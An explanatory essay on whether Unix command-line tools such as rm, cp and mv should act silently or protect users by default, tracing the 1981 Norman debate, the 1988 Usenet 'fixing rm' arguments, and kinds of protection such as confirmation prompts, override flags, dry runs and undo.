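# Trusting the user or protecting by default: how command-line tools should handle destructive commands

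## Silent commands and protective defaults explained

A command-line tool is a program that people run by typing its name, usually followed by the names of the files it should work on. Unix, the operating system that Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began at Bell Laboratories in 1969, made such tools common, and Linux and macOS still ship most of its original commands. Several of them can destroy data. `rm` (remove) deletes files, while `cp` (copy) and `mv` (move) can replace an existing file and permanently erase its contents. All three are silent tools, meaning that they normally act without asking for confirmation and print nothing when they succeed.

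Since at least 1981, critics have argued that command-line tools should protect people from their own errors, and defenders have answered that a tool should simply execute the commands it is given. The argument is mostly about defaults, or what a command does without special instructions. A protective default prevents or delays a destructive action unless the operator explicitly asks for it. The operator is whoever or whatever issues the command, which may be a person at a terminal, a stored list of commands, or an AI agent (a language-model system that issues commands itself to complete a task).

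### From typed line to running program

Users run tools such as `rm` through another program, the shell. The shell reads a line, splits it at the spaces, runs the program named by the first word and passes it the remaining words as arguments. By convention, an argument that starts with a hyphen is an option, or flag, that changes what the program does. In *The UNIX Time-sharing System*, a retrospective he presented in 1977, Ritchie stressed that the shell is an ordinary program without special privileges, which anyone can replace.

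A script is a file of commands that the shell runs in order, often with nobody watching. A pipe (`|`) feeds the output of one program into another. Ritchie's example is `who | wc`. `who` prints one line for each user on the system and `wc` counts lines, so together they count the users. If `who` also printed a heading, the count would be off. If `wc` prompted the user to choose between counting lines and words, the pipeline would not work, because `wc` takes its input from `who`, not from a person who could answer.

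Every program also returns a number, its exit status, when it ends. Zero means success and anything else means failure. People at a terminal rarely look at it, but a script can check it and stop when a step fails, so scripts can detect success even when a command prints nothing.

### What the shell does to `*` and `~`

The shell rewrites the command line before any tool runs. Under POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems that The Open Group (2024) publishes with the engineering body IEEE, the shell breaks the line into words, expands the words that contain special characters, redirects output to files if the line calls for it, and only then starts the command.

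Two expansions matter most for deletion. An asterisk stands for any run of characters, and the shell replaces a word that contains one with the names of all matching files. Bash, the shell of the GNU free-software project, inserts the names in sorted order, according to GNU's *Filename Expansion*. An asterisk at the start of a pattern skips names that begin with a dot, which Unix programs use for settings files. For example, `rm *` does not delete `.profile`, as CS50's *glob*, a copy of the manual page, explains. A tilde at the start of a word becomes the path of the user's home directory, which holds their personal files (GNU's *Tilde Expansion*). Quotation marks around either character turn the expansion off.

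Ritchie defended doing this work in the shell. The code then exists in one place and works the same way for every command, and a tool such as `rm` needs only to accept a list of names and delete them all, however the list was produced. The drawback is that `rm` receives the list but not the line the user typed.

### One space too many

Donald Norman, a cognitive psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, described the damage one stray space in an `rm` command can do. His article, *The truth about Unix* (Norman, 1981), circulated on Usenet as a draft that August, and the magazine *Datamation* printed it in November with a rebuttal by Mike Lesk (gwyn, 1981, *Important article about UNIX*). For example, a user might want to delete the two papers from a directory with five files: `budget.txt`, `letter.txt`, `paper.1`, `paper.2` and `thesis.txt`.

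| The user types | `rm` receives |
|---|---|
| `rm paper*` | `paper.1`, `paper.2` |
| `rm paper *` | `paper`, `budget.txt`, `letter.txt`, `paper.1`, `paper.2`, `thesis.txt` |

In the first line, the asterisk is part of the word `paper*`, which matches two names. In the second, the space makes the asterisk a separate word that matches everything, so `rm` receives six names, `paper` and the five real files. The standard's entry for `rm` (The Open Group, 2024) requires it to report a missing file and continue with the rest. It therefore deletes all five files, and the only visible sign of trouble is an error about the nonexistent `paper`.

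Norman's own version includes a file called `paper`, but the same error message still appears. The name is now in the list twice, once as typed and once from the asterisk, and `rm` has already deleted the file by the time it reaches the second entry. In both versions, `rm` deletes subdirectories only if given the flag `-r` (recursive). A stray space after a tilde can do more damage. `rm -r ~/old` deletes one old folder, while `rm -r ~ /old` deletes the user's entire home directory and then looks for a folder `/old` at the top of the disk.

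An error of this kind is a slip, in which the person intends the right action but types the wrong thing. A mistake is an error in the intention itself, such as deciding to delete `thesis.txt` in the belief that a copy exists elsewhere. Norman wanted to know why Unix did not check for the stray space. `rm` cannot easily do this because the shell expands the asterisk before `rm` runs, and six names from an expansion look the same as six names typed by hand. The shell does receive the asterisk, but in Ritchie's design it treats `rm` like any other program and has no record of which programs are destructive.

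### The slip against each kind of protection

The error is in the list of names, so a protection catches it only by showing the operator that list or reacting to something odd in it.

**Refusal.** `rm` already rejects some requests outright. The standard forbids it to remove the current directory, the parent directory or the root directory, which contains every other file on the system. The reason given in the standard is that `rm -r .*`, a natural attempt to delete all dot files, can also match `..`, the parent directory. These rules don't help here because all five files are legitimate targets. If `rm` also checked every name first and stopped when one was missing, it would have found no `paper` and left the other files alone, and a user who typed the right line would never have noticed the check. But this would break the many scripts that name files that may not exist and count on `rm`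 to carry on, as the standard requires.

`rm -i` shows a **confirmation prompt** for each file and waits for an answer. After the error about `paper`, the first prompt is for `budget.txt`, which the user never meant to delete. Someone who reads the prompts can answer no for the three wrong files and yes for the two papers, so only the papers are deleted. Someone who typed the command correctly still has to answer a prompt for every paper, whether there are two or two hundred.

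GNU *rm* has a milder option, `-I`, which asks once for the whole command if it names more than three files or removes directories recursively. Arch Linux's manual page describes this as less intrusive "while still giving protection against most mistakes". It works well in the example, where the correct command names two files and runs without a prompt, while the mistaken one names six and triggers a prompt. If the directory held forty papers, both commands would trigger the prompt, so the prompt alone would no longer signal a mistake.

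Prompts have two further drawbacks. With `-i`, `rm` reads its answers from its input even when that input is not a keyboard, so inside a pipeline it can consume a line of data and treat it as a reply. The standard also does not count a declined deletion as a failure, so a script cannot tell from an exit status of zero whether the file is still there. Unclear wording can also cause mistakes. Norman described an old Unix tool, `dsw`, that went through a directory asking for a yes or no on each file without explaining that yes meant delete. A user who typed yes to keep an important file deleted it instead.

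**Required override flag.** The tool refuses to run a destructive command until the user adds an option that turns off the protection for that command. GNU's `rm`, for example, won't recursively remove the root directory unless the command includes `--no-preserve-root`. If `rm` required `--force` before any deletion, the user in Norman's story would type `rm --force paper *` and still lose everything, because the flag would confirm only that the user wanted to delete something. A flag required only for long lists of files would work better, but it would add a word to each intended bulk deletion and tempt people to type it every time. That habit is already risky with the existing `-f` flag, which suppresses both confirmation prompts and messages about missing files, so `rm -f paper *` wouldn't even report that `paper` doesn't exist.

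**Dry run.** A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. Standard `rm` has no dry run, but `echo` can stand in for one because the shell expands the asterisk for every program alike and `echo` only prints its arguments. The Linux Documentation Project's *Globbing* shows `echo *` printing the five names in a five-file directory. Typing `echo rm paper *` would print all six names, with `budget.txt` second. This reveals the slip before any loss, provided the user reads the output and reuses the same line instead of retyping it. Users who typed the command correctly must still run a second command for each deletion. Some tools have a built-in preview and destroy nothing until the user explicitly tells them to, a design called opt-in destruction.

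Norman instead altered his own `rm` to move files to a directory named `deleted`, where they stayed until he logged off. With this design, a user can still delete the wrong file but can recover it during the same session. A correct deletion needs no extra keystroke, but it frees no disk space until the user logs off, which was a drawback in 1981, when storage was expensive. This is also the only one of these protections that can help a user who discovers a mistake an hour later.

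### What Unix does unless someone asks for more

| Operation | Result if the file exists and is writable | Optional protection |
|---|---|---|
| `rm b` | deletes `b` | `-i` asks about each file |
| `cp a b` | replaces the contents of `b` | `-i` asks before overwriting |
| `mv a b` | `a` takes the place of `b` | `-i` asks before overwriting |
| `command > b` | empties `b`, then fills it with the command's output | the shell's `noclobber` setting |

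Even by default, `rm` prompts for confirmation before deleting a write-protected file if a person is at the terminal. The `-f` option turns this prompt off. According to Arch Linux's manual page for `mv`, `-f` does the same for overwrite prompts.

The last row of the table differs from the others because the shell itself destroys the data. The shell handles redirection before it runs a command, so in `sort names > names` it empties the file `names` before `sort` reads it, and no protection inside `sort` could help. Norman found a warning in the Unix manual of the time about a similar case, `cat a b > a`. If a user turns on `noclobber` by typing `set -C`, the shell refuses to redirect output onto an existing regular file unless the user types `>|` in place of `>`. The extra character acts as a required override flag, but `noclobber` does not affect `rm`, `cp` or `mv`.

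People can also make `-i` their default by defining an alias, an abbreviation that the shell replaces with a longer command, so that `rm` becomes `rm -i`. Under the POSIX standard, a separately started shell does not inherit aliases, so this protects people when they type commands but does not change how their scripts run.

Ritchie wrote that his machine had ruined three or four files in the previous year, not counting files being created during a crash. He called that rate negligible compared with the number that users accidentally removed or overwrote. He recommended frequent backups, but as protection against disasters such as a disk head crash.

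### Why the early commands were so quiet

Unix commands are often silent partly because early terminals were slow. In *Basics of the Unix Philosophy*, Eric Raymond, a programmer who has written at length on Unix culture, traces the habit to the printing terminals of 1969, on which every unnecessary line wasted the user's time. Teletypes of the period printed ten or fifteen characters a second, so a full line of output took five seconds or more.

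Pipes were the second reason. Doug McIlroy, who invented them, advised programmers in 1978 to expect any program's output to become the input of another, to leave out extraneous information, and not to insist on interactive input. The third reason was the audience. Ritchie wrote that Unix met no specific need except Thompson's, and soon his own, for a pleasant place to write programs. A systems programmer who read Norman's draft complained that the creators of Unix had built it for their own use and had never planned for anyone else's.

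Writers on Unix history disagree about how much of this was principle. Peter Collinson, in *On the Design of the UNIX operating system*, argued that the designers were simply bad typists working on slow equipment, and that they invented the pipe to save themselves keystrokes. Akkerhuis (2016), in *Is the Teletype the unsung hero of Unix?*, dated the piece to 1983 and pointed it out to a mailing list of Unix historians who were debating the Teletype's influence. Collinson's article is a joke with a serious point, but its evidence is mostly about short names and one-character error messages, which have little bearing on whether a command should ask before it deletes. Ritchie attributed terseness partly to taste and partly to the way people combine programs. Raymond holds that the hardware started the habit and that good reasons have kept it going. The dates support his first point, since `rm`,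 `cp` and `mv` were in the first Unix manual of 1971, a year or more before Unix had pipes.

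## The case for trusting the user

Slow terminals no longer explain why `rm` acts without asking, so its defenders give other reasons, most of which start from an assumption about the user. Mike Gancarz wrote in *The UNIX Philosophy* (1995) that the creators of Unix assumed computer-literate users from the start, and that their whole approach depends on the idea that "the user knows what he is doing". Salewski (2011), in *Ideas for a Unix paper I'm writing*, quoted the passage to a mailing list of Unix historians and commented that every tool's design either makes this assumption or doesn't.

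Doug Gwyn, a programmer at the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, argued for trusting the user for years on Usenet, a network of discussion groups. In *rm etc*, Gwyn (1988) complained that many basic Unix utilities tried to help by guessing crudely at what people wanted, when they "should just do what they're told". He found that confirmation prompts mostly got in his way, and he thought they belonged in systems for novices, such as the Macintosh. Later, in *fixing rm*, Gwyn (1988) described the shell as designed "by good programmers for use by good programmers" and warned against ruining it for the sake of people who need their hands held.

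The best-known image for this attitude is the Hole Hawg, a Milwaukee Tool Company drill too powerful and expensive for homeowners. The novelist Neal Stephenson compared Unix to it in his essay *In the Beginning Was the Command Line*, and *Unix and the Hole Hawg* (Langston, 1999) circulated the passage by email. Stephenson was cutting a six-inch hole through an old plaster ceiling when the saw seized. The drill kept turning, spun him around with it and crushed one of his hands against a joist. He wrote that the Hole Hawg has none of the safety interlocks of a cheaper model and is dangerous because it "does exactly what you tell it to". He blamed himself for the accident and thought the danger lay in the user's failure to foresee the full consequences of an instruction.

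### Tracing Gwyn's maxim

The line people quote most often for this view is Gwyn's remark that Unix "was not designed to stop you from doing stupid things", since any such barrier would block clever things too. It is unclear where or when he first wrote it. The earliest copy with a firm date appears to be in a Linux users' guide. The web version of its chapter *Errors, Mistakes, Bugs, and Other Unpleasantries*, dated 1 April 1996, opens with a slightly different version, credited to Gwyn, in which Unix "was never designed to keep people from doing stupid things".

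The familiar wording appears in programmer Wolfgang Denk's Usenet signature. The collection that includes it, *USENET Signature Files*, is labeled "c.2000", but several other signatures there use an older style of network address and may be earlier. WIST's *Quotations by* (2004), an entry in an online quotation collection, gives the same wording and marks it only "(Attributed)".

The WIST entry has a second quotation with the same cautious mark, about the mistake of expecting an untrained person to use a computer properly when nobody expects this with cars, guns or power saws. That quotation does have a source, a Usenet post of 8 April 1991 by Gwyn (1991), in *Ware Ware Wizardjin*, which is some reason to credit the first attribution too. His signed posts of 1988 are better evidence of what he meant, since they give examples.

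Gwyn and those who agreed with him had five different arguments, and some hold up much better than others.

### A designer cannot tell a stupid command from a clever one

Gwyn gave two copy commands as examples. He did not mind if a tool refused `cp a a`, where `a` is an ordinary file. That request is pointless at best, and a copying program that opened its destination before reading its source would empty the file. But he would be annoyed if `cp /dev/tty32 /dev/tty32` refused, or asked whether he really knew what he was doing. Unix represents devices as files, and `/dev/tty32` is a terminal, so the command reads what someone types there and sends it back to the same screen. A simple rule against copying a file onto itself would block both commands.

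He also objected to an existing `rm` prompt that asked about overriding protection when someone tried to delete a write-protected file. He pointed out that the file had no protection against removal. Write permission on a Unix file controls changes to its contents, while permission to delete it depends on the directory that lists it. Whoever wrote the prompt had guessed at what users meant by write-protecting a file and had described the system wrongly.

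These are good examples of how a designer's guess can fail. But the maxim is an argument against prohibition, and a protective default with an override flag doesn't prohibit anything. If `rm *` prompts for confirmation and `rm -f *` does not, users can still make every clever deletion by typing three more characters.

Some stupid commands are also easy to recognize. `rm paper *`, with its stray space, has no sensible use. The asterisk already matches `paper` if it exists, so anyone who wanted to empty the directory would type `rm *`. A shell could flag that pattern before expanding it, which would fit Gwyn's own exception for "patently incorrect usage". But no shell can recognize a wrong command with an ordinary form. Whether `rm *` is a mistake depends on which files the user wants to keep.

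The remaining argument is that checks waste the user's time. In *fixing rm*, part of the same debate, John Chambers (1988) recalled his pleasure, after years on commercial systems, at finding a command that did what he told it and didn't complain. After people added checks to `rm`, he would type `rm aud/*`, cancel it with Control-C and retype the line with `-f`, cursing whoever had wasted his time.

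Having to type `-f` matters less than what else the flag turns off. It also silences the older prompt and the missing-file errors, so an expert who uses it to avoid the new check has less protection than the original silent `rm` gave. This is the best reply to the argument that a protective default prohibits nothing because users can override it. If the only override turns off several checks at once, the default can lead its most frequent users into the habit of working with no protection. A separate flag for each check would weaken this reply, but people would have more flags to remember.

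Whether prompts save time depends heavily on the user. In *fixing rm*, Mumaugh (1988) describes losing a day's work by typing `rm *.c`, which deletes a programmer's source files, instead of `rm *.o`, which deletes compiled files that are easy to rebuild. Suppose that answering a prompt takes roughly two seconds and that a lost day is eight hours. Prompts then save time if they prevent more than one such loss in every 14,400 deletions. If people catch only one slip in ten at the prompt, they have to slip more than once in every 1,440 deletions for prompts to save time. Mumaugh was one of four colleagues who ran into the problem within two days. Chambers reported that he had never pressed Return on such a typo, so the prompts only took up his time.

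A default has to suit both of them unless each can choose his own. Dhesi (1988), in *taming "rm \*"*, suggested that the shell ask "Are you sure?" about `rm *` and that experienced users define an alias to turn the question off. Chambers could then end his daily irritation by adding one line to a settings file on each machine he used. This also gives the work to the expert, who, unlike a beginner, knows that the alias is possible. It would still burden people who work on many machines or in other people's accounts, because they would meet the unmodified default again each time.

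### Prompts and chatter break pipes and scripts

McIlroy's advice against interactive input assumed that the program at the other end of a pipe might not have been written yet, so a programmer could not count on a person being there to answer. Brian Kernighan and Rob Pike made the general point in *The UNIX Programming Environment* (1984), in a passage that Salewski reproduced alongside the one from Gancarz. They wrote that a system's power comes more from the relationships among programs than from the programs themselves. A tool that stops to ask a question is useless when combined with other programs in this way.

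Mumaugh's group worked around this by modifying the shell. If the command was exactly `rm`, `del` or `delete` and a wildcard had matched something, the shell printed the full expanded command and asked for confirmation, but only when its input came from a terminal. Yao (1988), in *fixing rm*, had built something similar about ten years earlier, with a list of commands that the shell would always question after expanding a wildcard. Both changes gave the shell the list of destructive commands that Ritchie's design leaves out. Either one would have shown Norman's user all six names before `rm` ran.

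The terminal test answers most of the objection, but a terminal is only a rough sign that a person is paying attention. A script started from the keyboard normally inherits the terminal as its input, so the test could interrupt it halfway through, while the same script would run without interruption if a timer started it at night.

Richard O'Keefe raised a harder problem. The debate had grown out of the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that disrupted the Internet in November 1988, when a poster named Ron Elliott asked how many hours `rm *` had cost people over fifteen years and why vendors had not fixed it. O'Keefe (1988), in *Worm/Passwords*, imagined an `rm` that would delete only one file at a time. A user could still put the stray space in a loop:

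```
for F in * .o
do rm $F
done
```

This deletes every file, one by one. The same slip in a list passed to `xargs`, a program that turns its input into arguments for another command, does the same damage. A designer who wanted to fix `rm` would have to fix loops and `xargs` as well, and O'Keefe concluded that nobody can change just one thing. His loop also gets past Mumaugh's check, because the line that calls `rm` contains no wildcard. When people can combine small programs freely, a guard on one way of deleting files doesn't protect the others. That limits what a guard can achieve, but it is a weak reason to leave the most common way unguarded.

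The argument about unnecessary output is separate from the one about prompts. Raymond's rule of silence in *Basics of the Unix Philosophy* is that a program with nothing surprising to report should print nothing, and he adds that a well-designed program demands the user's attention only when necessary. He quotes the programmer Ken Arnold, who argued that terse output lets the next program in a pipe easily pick out what it needs, and that people can easily find important information if everything on the screen is important.

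Arnold's reason about pipes does not justify complete silence, because `rm` could report that it had deleted five files on standard error, which an ordinary pipe does not carry. His reason about people is stronger, and Norman's example even supports it. The complaint about a missing `paper` is the only line on the screen, so the user is likely to notice it. By then the files are gone, but the user can at least stop and look for a backup. Raymond's rule allows a warning when something surprising is about to happen, but `rm` has no information about which deletions would surprise the user.

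### A command that always does the same thing is predictable

People who use a command every day stop thinking about it, which is safe only if it behaves the same way each time. Stephenson complained about cheap drills partly for this reason, since they are meant to do what the user wants but fail in unpredictable ways. Another contributor to *fixing rm* applied the point to aliases, noting that a newcomer who copies commands from an expert's screen will get different results if the expert has redefined them. He compared redefining commands to making the word `if` mean `while` in a C program. Raymond makes a similar point with his rule of least surprise, and adds a warning from the programmer Henry Spencer that it is often better to make two things clearly different than almost the same.

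Yet a command that always asks for confirmation is just as predictable as one that never does. The predictability argument counts against inconsistent protections, and some are very inconsistent. Mumaugh's shell prompted before `rm *.c` but not before `/bin/rm *.c`, which runs the same program by its full path, or when the user typed out the same file names. Someone who came to rely on the prompt could easily delete files by a route that skipped it. The traditional `rm` is inconsistent too, because it normally prompts only for write-protected files.

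Predictability therefore favors whichever behavior people already know. In 1988, that meant deleting files without asking, and scripts and habits all over the Unix world depended on it. This is a serious argument against changing `rm`, but it doesn't apply to a new command that asks for confirmation from the start. Dhesi, who had proposed that the shell question `rm *`, recognized this and decided it would be even better to leave established commands alone and add a new one, `del`, for novices.

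Raymond's rule also depends on the audience. He advises designers to consider whether their users are end users, programmers or system administrators, because different things surprise each group. Norman's user would be surprised to find an empty directory, which is a worse surprise than the prompt was for Chambers.

### Protection belongs in a layer above

Bill Nowicki's *Misunderstanding about Unix* (1981) answered Norman's draft the same month it appeared. Nowicki accepted that consistency, simple models and memorable names were obviously good, but thought Norman had criticized the wrong thing. He argued that every level of a computer system has a user interface, which is its interface to the level above. Unix aimed to make the basic tools "simple but powerful" so that people could do as much as possible at higher levels. By Norman's reasoning, he wrote, all communication with computers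 is doomed because it uses ones and zeros, which are hard to remember. A level that suits a systems programmer does not suit a casual user, and the mistake is giving the casual user the wrong level.

Nowicki gave the example of two Stanford students who had written a replacement shell in the style of TOPS-20, an operating system for larger computers. It completed half-typed commands, offered help when the user typed a question mark, and let people delete a file, undelete it or remove it permanently. They could do this because Unix allows anyone to replace or wrap its basic tools. Nowicki said almost no other system allowed this.

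Two more principles of Unix design seem to support him. Thompson wrote in 1978 that the kernel, the core program that controls the machine, should make as few real decisions as possible because it is the only Unix code that users cannot replace. Raymond recommends separating mechanism, the things a system can do, from policy, the choices about how it should behave. Policy changes faster than mechanism, and hardwiring them together makes the policy harder to change and risks breaking the mechanism whenever someone changes the policy.

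Nowicki was right that the shell is the place to catch a stray space, since only the shell receives the asterisk. But the shell can't catch every mistake. Mumaugh's colleagues later had trouble with `rm -rf ..`, which deletes the parent directory and everything in it. The command has no wildcard, so their shell didn't stop it, and they had to add a check to `rm` itself.

Langston (1981) described such a layer at his site, where the staff gave novices with no interest in computer science a command called `del` that listed the files and waited for confirmation. About once a week, someone excitedly told him they had discovered a wonderful command called `rm` that did not ask. He would warn them about `rm * .bak`. The story shows a weakness in the layered approach, because users can still reach the unguarded command and it is more pleasant to use. Chambers went further, arguing that people who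 could not handle `rm` should not have `/bin`, the directory that holds it, among the places their shell searches for commands.

Nowicki also conceded that someone has to build the layer. He called it a real shame that users had to make the system more humane themselves, "and thus every wheel gets reinvented many times". The 1988 posts support his complaint. In *fixing rm*, Wall (1988), who created the Perl programming language, told everyone to leave `rm` alone and give new users an alias to a program that moved files aside for a few days before discarding them. Gustafson, also in *fixing rm*, asked whether everybody hadn't already redefined `rm` to move files to a trash directory, and posted his own short script for doing it. The script moves each file with `mv -f`, which replaces existing files without prompting, so deleting a second file called `notes` from another folder destroys the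 first one in the trash. Such oversights are easy to make when people write their own protection, and the author may not notice until he needs the file.

Thompson's principle supports this case less than it seems to. He wanted few decisions in the kernel because nobody could replace it. Anyone can replace `rm`, so that reason does not apply to it. Deleting without asking is also already a policy, at least for a person who types the command directly. Nowicki could answer that such a person should use something else, but people do type `rm`, and most systems provide it.

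The disagreement is about who installs the protective layer. If the system's supplier ships it switched on, users are protected by default, as Norman wanted, though by a different part of the system. If each site or person must add it, the people most likely to need it depend on knowing an expert. Layering is a sound argument about where protection should go, but Nowicki's regret suggests that he did not think it settled whether protection should be included from the start.

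### Guarded tools breed careless users

The last argument is that protection can teach people habits that are dangerous on systems without it. *fixing rm* (Clare, 1988) quotes and answers a post by John Mackin, who had seen plenty of users on systems where `rm` asked about each file by default. They habitually cleaned up directories with `rm *`, presumably because they could then answer yes or no to each file. On a system with an ordinary `rm`, the same habit would delete everything. Mackin concluded that nobody should install such protections.

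Some people who used dangerous tools have described the opposite effect. After a few accidents with the Hole Hawg, Stephenson's heart pounded whenever he prepared to use it. Chambers wrote that when he had typed something risky, his right little finger automatically paused above the Return key, giving him time to think.

Geoff Clare's reply to Mackin addresses the cause of the problem, which is that `rm` asks before deleting each file on some machines but not on others. Users who typed `rm *` were not careless, since it is a sensible way to pick through files on a machine that asks about each one. Clare's solution was to call the safe command `del` and give novices a dummy `rm` that printed a warning. If they typed `del` on another machine, they would only get a "not found" error. They would then know that the local command was `rm` and that it was dangerous.

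The claim that unguarded tools make people careful is also doubtful. Mumaugh and his three colleagues were using an ordinary `rm` when all four accidentally deleted files within two days. After they added the confirmation, some people answered yes by habit until they had done it "one too many times", and then, he wrote, they learned. In his account, people learned caution from losing files, whether or not the tool was guarded. Chambers was describing only his own experience when he wrote of his disciplined finger, and people who found Unix too dangerous were unlikely to post to a group for Unix experts. Nobody in the debate had a more precise count than Langston's "about once a week".

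Comparisons with machinery do not save the argument, because people who are trained to use a machine still benefit from its safeguards. Trained carpenters use power saws with blade guards, and trained drivers wear seat belts. In the 1991 thread, the pseudonymous poster der Mouse supported Gwyn in *Ware Ware Wizardjin* (1991) by observing that when someone misuses a paint sprayer, everybody asks why they did not learn to use it, and nobody demands sprayers for novices. Gwyn replied that there was an alarming trend toward holding manufacturers liable for all misuse, and mentioned lawn mowers with labels warning people to keep their feet away from the blades.

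The drill is also a poor match for `rm` because the Hole Hawg's danger and usefulness come from the same torque. A drill that stopped at every obstruction would be worse, but an `rm` that asked for confirmation could still delete the same files. Stephenson's diagnosis, that users fail to imagine the consequences of their instructions, fits mistakes better than slips. Norman's user knew what `rm` would do and had a correct plan, but accidentally pressed the space bar once. More respect for the tool helps prevent such slips only if it makes people reread the line.

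### "Trust the programmer" in C

The C language, which Ritchie created for writing Unix, has a formal version of the same principle. C lets a program write to memory it should not touch, which can cause anything from a crash to a security hole, and leaves it to the programmer to prevent this. The committee that maintains the C standard keeps a list of phrases that express the "spirit of C". An older version, which the web page *spirit of c* reproduces from the committee's published rationale, begins with "Trust the programmer" and "Don't prevent the programmer from doing what needs to be done". Like Gwyn's maxim, the second phrase is an objection to prevention.

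The committee has since qualified the list. With the 2011 revision, C11, it added the item "Make support for safety and security demonstrable". Its charter for the next major revision, *Programming Language C*, kept both old phrases and the new one. In a separate document on its mission, the committee went further and wrote that the language should take into account that programmers "need the ability to check their work". In the same document, it asked that new versions accept most existing code and avoid silently changing what a working program does, which is Dhesi's reason for leaving `rm` alone.

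The committee thus responded to the dangers of trust by adding ways of checking while keeping the freedom to do what needs doing. Applied to deletion, this approach supports a dry run more directly than a prompt or a refusal. It gives less support to a tool with no preview, where users are trusted to be right but can't check. The comparison also makes `rm` look safer than it is. A C programmer can compile and test a program many times before it touches anything valuable, while someone who types `rm` is usually working on the only copy.

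## The case for protective defaults

Donald Norman had been a heavy user of computers for twenty years when he criticized Unix in a 1981 article. He had still copied an old file over a new one, copied a file into itself until the system collapsed, and emptied a directory by typing an extra space. Norman wrote that the motto of the system's designers seemed to be "let the user beware". Yet in a note printed with the article, he called himself a friend of Unix and said he would use nothing else.

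Much of Norman's complaint was about silence. People need feedback to keep an accurate mental picture of what a machine is doing. His example was `ed`, the standard text editor, which he had used for a year to study how people cope with a difficult program. A user typed `a` to start adding text and a line containing only a period to stop. `ed` printed nothing at either point, so people typed commands into their documents, or typed text when `ed` was in command mode. But Norman also found the programs in Berkeley's version of Unix too wordy, and he saw no need to explain everything to users or talk down to them.

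### Strange names and lost files

Much of the article complains about command names such as `cat`, which lists a file, and `grep`, which searches one. These complaints are the easiest to answer. In his rebuttal in *Datamation*, Mike Lesk of Bell Labs described an experiment in which T. K. Landauer, K. Galotti and S. Hartwell taught people a text editor with the commands "append", "delete" and "substitute" renamed "allege", "cypher" and "deliberate". The odd names had little effect on how long people took to learn the editor. Bad defaults are also a more serious problem than bad names, which only slow beginners down, because they can make anyone lose a file.

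Norman's complaints about destruction are fewer and more serious.

| Command | What the user loses | What the program could check first |
|---|---|---|
| `q` (quit) in `ed` | all changes since the last save | whether any changes are unsaved |
| `cp a b` or `mv a b` | the old contents of `b` | whether `b` already exists |
| `cat paper* > paper.all` | disk space, as the file fills with copies of itself | whether the output file is also an input |
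| `rm paper *` | every file in the directory | whether every name exists |

A check is more useful when the program can detect something the user may have missed. Someone who quits `ed` with unsaved work has probably forgotten to save it, and someone who copies a file to `b` may not know that `b` already exists. In both cases the program can warn the user and stay silent the rest of the time. `rm` is harder to protect because the files it is told to delete are supposed to exist, so their existence doesn't suggest a mistake. Norman's case is therefore stronger for `cp`, `mv` and `ed` than for `rm`, its best-known example, although scripts that rely on `cp` to replace old files would still need a way around the check.

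The history of `ed` supports this. Norman was describing the sixth edition of Unix, from 1975, and Lesk pointed out that `ed` had for some years warned users who tried to quit without saving. Unix's maintainers had already accepted a protective default where a program could detect that work was about to be lost.

### What the Unix programmers answered

Norman had left his draft in an open file and asked colleagues for comments. Someone posted it to Usenet under a false address, and he found out only when people told him. He later recalled receiving more than thirty single-spaced pages of taunts and having to defend himself before a packed auditorium at Bell Labs.

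Some of the replies were good. A Berkeley programmer who signed himself Mark showed that Norman had compared an old Bell Labs system with a new Berkeley one and had credited Berkeley with improvements made at Bell Labs. He also explained that people tended to leave alone whatever was not obviously horrible, because a change such as renaming the directory `/usr` to `/user` would infuriate most users and break many programs. Another poster thought many of the criticisms were right but the facts "categorically wrong". Others just defended Unix as a system for experts. One conceded that Unix was not geared to the naive user, asked "So what?", and proposed raising the level of the users. Stephen Wolff had seen a sign in a retirement community saying that old age was not for sissies, and he added that Unix wasn't either. James Jones replied that putdowns answered nothing, and that he assumed Wolff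 had never accidentally destroyed a file system.

In a parallel discussion of Unix on large machines, a poster at Stanford's AI laboratory described a hazard that Norman had missed. When a program opens an existing file to write a new version, Unix discards the old contents at once, so if the program fails halfway, both versions are lost. The poster said that about once a month his system's password file disappeared when several people tried to change their passwords at the same time. Keeping the old file until the new one was complete would have been a protective default that required no prompt or extra typing. But he thought that this flaw, unlike many others in Unix, could no longer be fixed without breaking compatibility.

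Lesk gave the most considered answer. He agreed that computing was moving towards systems that refuse dangerous-looking commands, but he doubted that designers could foresee every error, since programmers find it hard enough to handle correct input. He preferred the "undo" command in Berkeley's editor `vi`, which reversed a change however complicated the command that made it. "Human hindsight is undoubtedly better than machine foresight", he wrote. Lesk was arguing against prompts and refusals, and he conceded the rest of Norman's case. Norman's own remedy, the `deleted` directory, was an undo for `rm`. The two men disagreed about names and terseness, but they wanted much the same ability to undo a deletion, which the `rm` of the day did not provide.

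Lesk also asked for experiments, as did Ned Horvath, posting as ech (1982), in *Reply to UNIX Objections*. Horvath worked with experimental psychologists and thought Norman's article was an attack with no measurements and no clear proposal. He kept a manual beside his terminal, just as his lawyer kept a law library, and saw nothing wrong with having to learn a tool. He was right about the missing measurements, but Norman had made a proposal on this point, his altered `rm`. Aaronson (1982), in *An evaluation of Unix in the psychology computer laboratory*, partly filled the gap with a questionnaire for psychologists who used the system. Their answers suggested that Unix was poor by human-factors criteria and good by programming and systems criteria, which matches Norman's verdict almost exactly. But opinions of a system's friendliness can't show how often people lose files or whether a different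 default would prevent those losses.

Nearly forty years later, Clem Cole, who had met Unix in the 1970s after using other systems, thought Norman's article was a case of "baby duck" syndrome, in which people attach themselves to the first system they learn and find every other one strange (Cole, 2020, *A Paper by dmr in 1984*). He recalled that newcomers to computing did not find Unix that difficult. His explanation is plausible for the complaints about command names, but it does less to explain the complaints about destruction, because people who have never used another computer also want to recover lost files.

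### Why experts slip too

Norman's work on human error is the best reason to think that people often lose files for reasons other than ignorance, in which case "learn the tool" is less useful advice. His *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983) studies slips, which are actions people did not intend. It argues that many features of existing systems encourage slips, and that designers who classify slips can make them less frequent and less harmful.

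Skilled users still make slips because they perform practiced actions automatically. *Types of Error*, a university handout, sets out three levels of behavior that the engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished. At the knowledge-based level, people reason about an unfamiliar situation. At the rule-based level, they recognize a familiar situation and apply a stored rule. At the skill-based level, they have learned an action so well that they perform it without conscious attention. A beginner who deletes a file has to think about what `rm` does and which names to give it. An expert decides to clear out the old papers and types the command automatically. Training moves typing commands to the skill-based level, where errors are slips rather than mistakes.

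Experts also type more commands, so they can slip more often than beginners despite being more accurate. Suppose a beginner types 10 commands a day and slips once in every 500, while an expert types 200 a day and slips once in every 5,000. The beginner slips once every 50 days and the expert once every 25. These figures are invented, but any expert whose volume of work has grown faster than their accuracy will slip more often than they did as a beginner.

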